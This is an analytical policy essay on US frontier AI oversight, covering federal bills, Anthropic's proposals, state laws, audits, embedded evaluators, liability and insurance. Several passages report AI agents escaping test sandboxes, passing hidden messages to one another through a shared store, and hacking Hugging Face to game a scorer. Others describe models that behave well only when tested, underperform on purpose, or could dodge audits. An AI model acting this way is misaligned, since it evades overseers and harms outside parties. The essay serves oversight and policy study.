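By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to make review compulsory. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous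 models, but Hashim and colleagues identify important differences among them.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Basis for a block | The Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | The government judges the model dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |
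| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally or releases it, and models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. It could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Inspecting finished models could not address the danger of automated research, which comes from how fast models improve.

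Government testers would have access to classified information about threats and would not depend on developers for business. But they would have to be very good, and the government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. Private evaluators can expand faster in principle, though someone has to make sure they are independent. Schiff favours outsiders who work inside the companies. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he called truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions. The Senate negotiators were divided on this too. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

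The MONITOR Act has the strictest rule on release, since the developer must wait for permission. Under the other two, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the government has to step in to stop a release. If the agency has a backlog, a licence requirement delays safe models along with dangerous ones, while the other approach may let a dangerous model through. Developers can usually correct a dangerous release if the model is closed, but not if its weights are public, so there is a reasonable case for requiring permission only before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. That would treat open models more strictly and would need very good tests to be fair.

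None of the bills is reported to make that distinction. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, doesn't mention open-weight models, and neither does the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Any of the bills could nearly ban open frontier models if its standards assumed that developers can monitor users. A later draft could also exempt published weights, which would repeat the White House's exclusion.

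All three bills take the same approach to state law, a marked change from the summer. The FRONTIER Act's July version would have overridden some state AI safety laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the laws would be overridden immediately, while the private evaluators meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish. It also complained that the bill let developers decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the November revision set a federal minimum that states could exceed and added a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves.

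States may use that freedom soon. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. A developer that keeps its weights private could probably comply with a California order by cutting off users in the state. But if a developer published its weights anywhere, people in California could download them, so one state's block on publication would affect the whole country.

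The bills' start dates are a weak point. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would have been June 2028 even if Congress had passed the bill on the day the draft came out. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did much to prompt these bills, only eight months before that draft. The other two bills depend on evaluators, so the warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation applies to them as well, and they could take effect before anyone is qualified to carry out the tests.

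Congress could shorten the wait by immediately requiring developers to submit their models for the tests CAISI already runs. This temporary requirement could take effect before standards are finished. At first, the agency would find some problems it could not act on, but the emergency power would cover the worst cases.

### Anthropic's limits on the power to block

Anthropic's June framework is more cautious about government power than any of the three bills. One of its options is a closed list of violations. The agency could act only if:

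1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
2. the evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested;
3. the evaluator did not have enough time or access; or
4. the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Three of these are about whether the review was done properly. Only the last is about danger, and it requires a finding from someone other than the agency. This makes it hard for an official to block a model just because the company has annoyed the president. But if the government's own experts found a way to make a pathogen with the model that the evaluator had missed, the agency might have no grounds to act. In its framework, Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job itself. That body's findings could then count,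 which might solve this problem.

Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is a good compromise for models whose weights are about to be published, since the agency could act within hours but would have to justify the block in court within weeks. Anthropic also wants models with equal capabilities to face the same standards and developers to have a fast way to challenge decisions. It presents all these as options that lawmakers can combine.

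Anthropic later showed members of Congress a narrower proposal, a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

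Whether a model can be blocked depends mostly on the word "imminent." Tests before release can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to use it that way. A judge who took the word literally might have to refuse a block in the cases the law was written for. The triggers also leave out automated research, the fourth risk in Anthropic's own framework. The draft would have overridden some state laws, whereas the framework recommended that Congress do this only if it enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

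Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic had told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. The general structure does match, but the framework's fourth violation requires only a significant risk, not an imminent one. After the criticism, the company promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

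The dispute shows how much depends on the trigger's wording, even among words that all sound strict. An agency could stop a model that worries its experts if the trigger uses "significant" or "unacceptable", but might need evidence of an actual plot if it uses "imminent".

### Is release the right checkpoint?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects that release is the wrong time to check a model. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it. During that time the model may write code for the company's own systems or help train its successor, and thieves may steal its weights.

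The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection. OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests, so a review before public release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would improve on this by moving the first check to before internal use. But testing can itself be dangerous, and a check that consists of more tests doesn't remove that danger. Containment rules have to apply from the moment a developer starts running a capable model, even if no one has evaluated it yet.

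Developers produce many versions of a model during training and discard most of them, so fully reviewing each one would take up nearly all the evaluators' time. It would make more sense to require a short test whenever capabilities or compute rise by a set amount, and a longer one before a developer gives a model wide access to the developer's own systems. Anthropic's framework takes a small step towards this. Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale.

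Release still deserves its own check, because it greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model.

### How much a month of testing can show

Testers can fit a lot of testing into 30 days by running tests in parallel, though measuring rare failures takes a very large number of trials. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that a model tries to escape its controls in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions. They would need about 30,000 sessions without an attempt, because a model that tried to escape at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no attempt in that many sessions. If each session simulated eight hours of work, the tests would take 240,000 hours, which about 333 copies of the model could finish in 30 days.

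A frontier developer could easily run that many copies. Checking the results is harder, since someone has to make sure that 30,000 long transcripts contain no subtle escape attempts, probably with the help of another AI model. A model that passed could still try to escape almost 100 times a day if customers ran a million sessions daily.

Some tests can't be sped up by adding computers. For instance, a laboratory trial with human novices is difficult to fit into a month. A government that needs results quickly has to rely on written questions, which may overestimate how much a model helps someone with no laboratory experience.

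The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. It recommended carrying out the blueprint in sequence, because some steps can't begin until others are finished. If an agency has to pass or fail models before it has reliable tests, it will probably block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones.

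A more basic problem is that the calculation above assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models increasingly distinguish between the two. A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation could complete any number of clean sessions without revealing how it would behave elsewhere.

A model's ability to notice that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so if it breaks into a simulated network, testers know it has the skill to do so. It might hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, but testers can make this harder by training it further on the task. A model can much more easily mislead testers about how it chooses to behave. Testers can use realistic settings, replay real requests and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it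 has noticed the test, but none of these methods guarantees an accurate result.

A regulator should therefore rely less on a good test result for loss of control than on one for hacking, and treat any approval as provisional. Uncertainty about such tests is a stronger reason against publishing a model's weights than against other kinds of release, because nobody can withdraw published weights if the model's behaviour changes.

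### What the Constitution allows

American courts are suspicious of prior restraint, meaning government action that stops speech before it happens. This would protect AI models only if publishing one counts as speech, which the courts have not settled.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

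A government would rely on the second case to defend a block on model weights. It would argue that the weights are numbers nobody can read for their ideas, and that its concern is what the model does. Developers would answer that researchers learn from published weights and build on them, as programmers do with source code. The government's position looks stronger for a model that helps people make weapons than for one that only gives offensive answers.

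Publishing a model's weights resembles speech more than selling access to a hosted model does. A hosted model is easier to compare with a commercial product, and Congress can require approval for products, as it does for medicines. The constitutional objection is therefore likely to be strongest for open-weight models, where blocking a model before release matters most.

If courts did treat a release as speech, a licensing system might survive only with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide by a short deadline and must go to court and prove its case to block a film, and that a judge must rule promptly. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a challenge on these grounds because of its approval requirement. Anthropic's court-enforcement option comes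 close to meeting the test, because the agency would have to sue and any temporary block would expire.

Government oversight also faces legal limits unrelated to speech. A president can't create a general licensing requirement by order, which helps explain why the June scheme is voluntary. Congress would have to pass a law, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If a statute let an official block any "unacceptably dangerous" model without defining the term, the first developer whose model was blocked would ask a court to define it. A statute that listed the tests, the evidence required and the deadlines would take longer to write but would be easier to defend in court.

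## Independent audits, published safety reports and incident reports

Congress has passed none of these bills, but a developer can be held accountable without needing permission to release a model. If it must publish its safety rules, let outsiders check whether it followed them, and must report serious failures, it can't quietly ignore its own promises. Regulators can punish it for lying about them, and customers can switch to another developer.

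### One safety claim, from test to correction

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework that it won't release a model unless the safeguards stop at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. Its staff send the model 2,000 such requests. Another AI model grades the answers and finds useful help in 12 of them, or 0.6%. When the company releases the model, it publishes a report stating that fewer than 1% of dangerous requests got through.

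Someone who reads the report can check only the arithmetic, but an outside evaluator with access to the transcripts can also check the grading. The evaluator asks biologists to read a random sample of 400 of the 1,988 answers that the grader marked harmless, and they find useful help in six. If the sample is typical, the grader missed about 30 dangerous answers and the real failure rate is about 2.1%. The sample is small, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.8%, but that whole range is above the company's limit.

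The developer objects that three of the six answers contain only textbook material. If the evaluator agrees, the estimate falls to about 1.3% and the plausible range starts below 1%, so nobody can be sure whether the company kept its promise. If the evaluator disagrees, it publishes its disagreement so readers can judge each side's reasons. The company then improves the filter, tests it on new requests and publishes a corrected report, but the model may have been on sale the whole time.

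The evaluator can change the developer's legal position, even though it can't stop the release. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover the developer's original claim, but it would be much harder to apply if the developer repeated the claim after reading the evaluator's findings.

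The legal risk of an audit also gives developers a reason not to request one. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. If audits are optional, the companies that expect the worst findings have the most reason to skip them.

### What the three state laws require

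California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company can write much of the paperwork once. The table lists the main duties of large developers under each law, using the amended version of New York's.

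| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, describing the developer's approach | Yes, describing its measures in detail | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
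| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, responds to the danger and protects unreleased weights. The report on each new model summarises the results and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include this report in the "system cards" they already publish with their models, which keeps the cost down.

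Illinois also wants large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly answer Toner's objection that a check at release comes too late, though the state receives only the developer's own account.

From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The earlier version of the bill bars a large developer that hasn't done so from developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois. The agency collects contact details but doesn't judge the model, so the requirement only resembles a licence.

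The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate of $65 billion equals about $1 million every eight minutes. The laws therefore rely heavily on embarrassment and on developers' fear that a public violation will bring stricter rules or lawsuits.

### What SB 53's first year exposed

AEI concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a source of evidence for better rules later, much as Amodei defends disclosure laws. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies are supposed to verify it.

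Oversight has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law had no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the biology example, the attorney general would have had no reason to suspect anything.

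SB 53 also did not cover the year's best-known incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the law's main sponsor, says that omission was a mistake.

The definitions in the Illinois bill, which closely follow California's, suggest why. They recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

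- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

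Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Only the last definition might fit, and a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every word of it. If thieves stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the first definition would not require the developer to report it until someone was injured, when the report would be of little use. A better rule would cover any theft of frontier weights and any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

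Companies have publicly disclosed some incidents of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from Anthropic's tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed escapes from test environments. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but outsiders can't tell how many similar cases any company has kept to itself.

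Even when a developer must report an incident, the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes this problem. Airlines can't erase a flight recorder after a crash, but an AI company that quickly deletes conversations to protect its users' privacy might destroy the only record of what its model did. Legislators could require a developer to stop routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, and to keep the exact version of the model involved.

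Reports also go to different agencies in each state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials notice when the same failure occurs at two companies. The public would learn less than officials, because the Illinois bill exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and provides only for anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2029.

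The most basic gap is that a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no American law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. The group also says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments within the past two years. Illinois lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company in the biology example could therefore lower its limit from 99% to 97% and be in compliance again, though readers would notice the change and the company would have to defend it.

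### From disclosure to audits

State legislators have tried several times to require independent audits. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois was the first state to keep the requirement.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The bill entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must describe the method, name the people involved and explain any material departure from the rules. The developer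 then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This would catch a company that promised to test for biological risk and didn't. It might not catch the grading error in the example, because an auditor could stop after confirming that the company ran the promised test. Whether the auditor finds the error depends largely on whether they read "internal controls" to include the quality of the tests.

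California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but SB 53 still lets developers decide whether to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations, which have the expertise and methods to evaluate risks from AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

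The California agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations, and Illinois's audit requirement starts the same day. A developer preparing for its first Illinois audit may therefore have no California-approved body to choose from.

### How much an auditor can see

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust.

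At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

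In the biology example, a level 1 auditor might regrade the transcripts the company sent. A level 2 auditor might also interview the staff who ran the test and look into whether the company ran it several times and reported only the best result. To rule out a cover-up, an auditor would need to know it had seen every run, perhaps from records of all the computing the company used. A company could probably defeat such a check today by leaving some of its computing out of the records.

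Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. These targets are sensible, but they mean that the audits available now assume the company is basically honest. Such audits can find mistakes, carelessness and wishful thinking, but they are a much weaker protection against fraud.

Audits also go out of date. A developer can change a model, a filter or an access rule at any time, and a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with checks after major releases and continuous automated monitoring. Illinois's yearly audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to delay a release. But if a company earns most of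 its money from a model within a few months, it might replace the model before the audit arrives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to keep up is to put evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last three study how AI models behave or work internally.

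METR has wider access at Anthropic. Someone with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about, for example by reading a worried discussion among engineers. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so a problem that falls between two scopes might go unnoticed. But OpenAI gets four organisations with different skills, and they may disagree with one another. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

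Outside evaluators of Anthropic and OpenAI can publish their own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the company fixes it, but a three-month delay could keep a critical report from customers until they had moved on to the next model. Both companies could make these powers easier to trust by having the evaluator announce each redaction or delay and the reason for it.

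Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Both have daily access, but the METR staff don't have the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so it has to consider whether it will lose its access if it writes a harsh report.

### The White House accord

The federal government has also asked for outside auditors, without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

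Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, a step that Mascellino's four layers don't include.

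The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

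Companies face no penalty for missing these dates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", while Trump has described it as morally binding. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 30 December and not receive its first report until 2028.

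The dates are still useful because they make the promises easier to check. In January, journalists can ask all six companies whom they hired, what the auditor may see and who will read the report. OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to name evaluators they already work with. Any signatory that has never given outside evaluators access will have more to do before the deadline.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

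An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois bill forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the audit's result. Anthropic's June framework has a similar rule on financial interests. These rules stop the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor could still soften a report in the hope of being hired again.

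A developer can also benefit from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five qualified evaluators each have an 80% chance, independently, of noticing a certain flaw. If a government agency picks one at random, that evaluator will miss the flaw 20% of the time. If the developer can ask all five for a preliminary opinion and hire one that saw no problem, it will find such an evaluator 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

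To keep auditors independent of developers, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between the two. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out or support these audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, though they also know the practical problems better than most.

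A stronger remedy would have developers pay into a common fund and an agency assign the auditors at random. Illinois already plans to divide its administrative costs among large developers, so it has a way to collect the money. Good evidence for this approach comes from a 2013 study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

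The researchers made several changes at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the effect. Remeasuring smoke is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about loss of control. But a second evaluator could regrade a random sample of answers, as in the biology example, and auditors who knew this might happen would probably take more care.

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that there aren't many. People with the right skills also move often between organisations. Since contributing to the Carnegie study, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread expertise and needn't compromise anyone, but if evaluators had to wait two years after an audit before joining a developer, some people would never become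 evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations work together in consortia, which would give them more breadth but wouldn't create more experts.

Redaction can weaken even a good auditor's work. The Illinois bill lets a developer remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security if it describes what it removed and why. Officials who request the audit report also receive it subject to those redactions. The bill protects any unredacted copies they hold from disclosure, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one. It would be safer to guarantee them an unredacted copy. The public doesn't need instructions for getting past a filter, but someone outside the company should be able to check that it isn't using redactions to hide embarrassing findings.

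### What these duties can ask of an open-weight developer

These duties suit open-weight developers better than rules about monitoring users do, because a developer can meet most of them before it releases the weights. The Illinois bill counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so releasing the weights triggers the same reporting requirement as launching a closed service. The developer must publish the report no later than the model.

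To be useful, an open-weight developer's safety report should be based on tests of the model with its safeguards removed, and an outside evaluator should say whether it agrees with the report's conclusion. The evaluator has to finish this review before the model is released, because correcting the report later won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Open models have one advantage in audits. A file's digital fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the evaluator publishes the fingerprint of the weights it tested, anyone can confirm that the developer released the same model, and other researchers can repeat the tests. Users of a closed service have to trust that the company hasn't changed the model since the audit.

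Incident reports work less well for downloaded models, because the developer may learn of an attack only from the news. Illinois's 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The state will also accept reports from the public, so a victim or a hosting company could report an attack before the developer does.

The wording leaves two ways around the duties. Giving a model to others mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. This sensibly lets a developer share weights with testers, but it might also have covered the first LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers and which soon leaked. The revenue limit is the bigger problem. A frontier developer that earns less than $500 million a year has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't have to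 publish its risk assessments or get an audit. As with Anthropic's proposed thresholds, companies that give their models away are the most likely to be exempt.

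## Liability, penalties and protection for whistleblowers

Audits and incident reports help outsiders find out what a developer did, and liability determines what the developer then has to pay. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them a loss the law recognises. Carelessness is hard to prove for frontier AI because the field has no settled standard for containing a model. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

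Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that the defendant's activity or a product defect caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. Under one test, which a plaintiff explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, or whether training one is abnormally dangerous.

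A civil penalty is money that a company pays the government for breaking a rule. The government has to prove the violation but usually doesn't have to prove that it harmed anyone. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, alongside claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At the maximum rate, a misleading statement would cost $10,000 if the court counted it once and $10 billion if the court counted it once for each of a million readers.

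Insurance is a contract under which an insurer covers specified losses in return for a premium. It doesn't give anyone new grounds to sue. A claimant normally still has to prove that the company is liable, and the policy has to cover that kind of loss.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a precaution that prevents a 0.1% chance of $50 billion in harm. The precaution is worth taking because it costs less than the expected loss of $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion), and a judge using the Hand formula would find the developer negligent for skipping it.

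But if the company can pay only $5 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is $5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million to avoid that cost. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $45 million of expected loss. Economists call such a company judgement-proof.

| Situation | Company's expected cost if it skips the precaution | Does the precaution save it money? |
|---|---|---|
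| The company can pay all $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| The company can pay $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| The company can pay $5 billion, and victims have an even chance of winning | $2.5 million | No |
| The company and its insurer can pay $25 billion, and the premium reflects the risk | $25 million | Yes |

Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but it wouldn't give the company more money to pay them. This is the main reason advocates of testing before release think liability alone is too weak. Liability works well for fraud or a data breach, where the company can afford the damages. It works worst for an engineered pandemic, where the damages would exceed what the company could pay. A test can find a dangerous model however little money its developer has.

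The example assumes that managers care only about money, which is too cynical, since most people would spend a good deal to avoid causing a disaster. Liability also has an advantage over testing rules, because a regulator has to know which precautions to require, while a company that faces the full cost of an accident has a reason to look for precautions nobody else has thought of. It makes sense to have both, as Anthropic proposes in its June framework. Under that framework, a developer that complied with the federal rules would get neither immunity from state liability law nor a presumption in its favour.

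Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay for harm the company causes. In the example, the company and its insurer together have to be able to pay more than $20 billion before the precaution saves money. The insurer also has to inspect developers and charge less to those that take the precaution, because a careful developer would gain nothing if they all paid the same premium. An insurer that inspected developers would be a useful evaluator because it would lose its own money if it were too lenient.

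American nuclear power is the obvious precedent. Reactor owners must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is a huge sum for insurers but only about a third of the harm in the example. Insurers also have little experience of AI accidents to base premiums on, and a fault in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

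Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed another remedy, in which courts would award very large punitive damages for near misses. Suppose skipping the precaution also creates a 1% chance of a small accident. A court could make the company face the missing $45 million of expected loss by adding $4.5 billion ($45 million divided by 1%) to the damages for that accident. The company could just about pay that, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the accident cost its victim $1 million, punitive damages would therefore rarely reach $10 million.

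### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably a near miss of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access. But they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, used the store to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

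Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The attack didn't help them cheat, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

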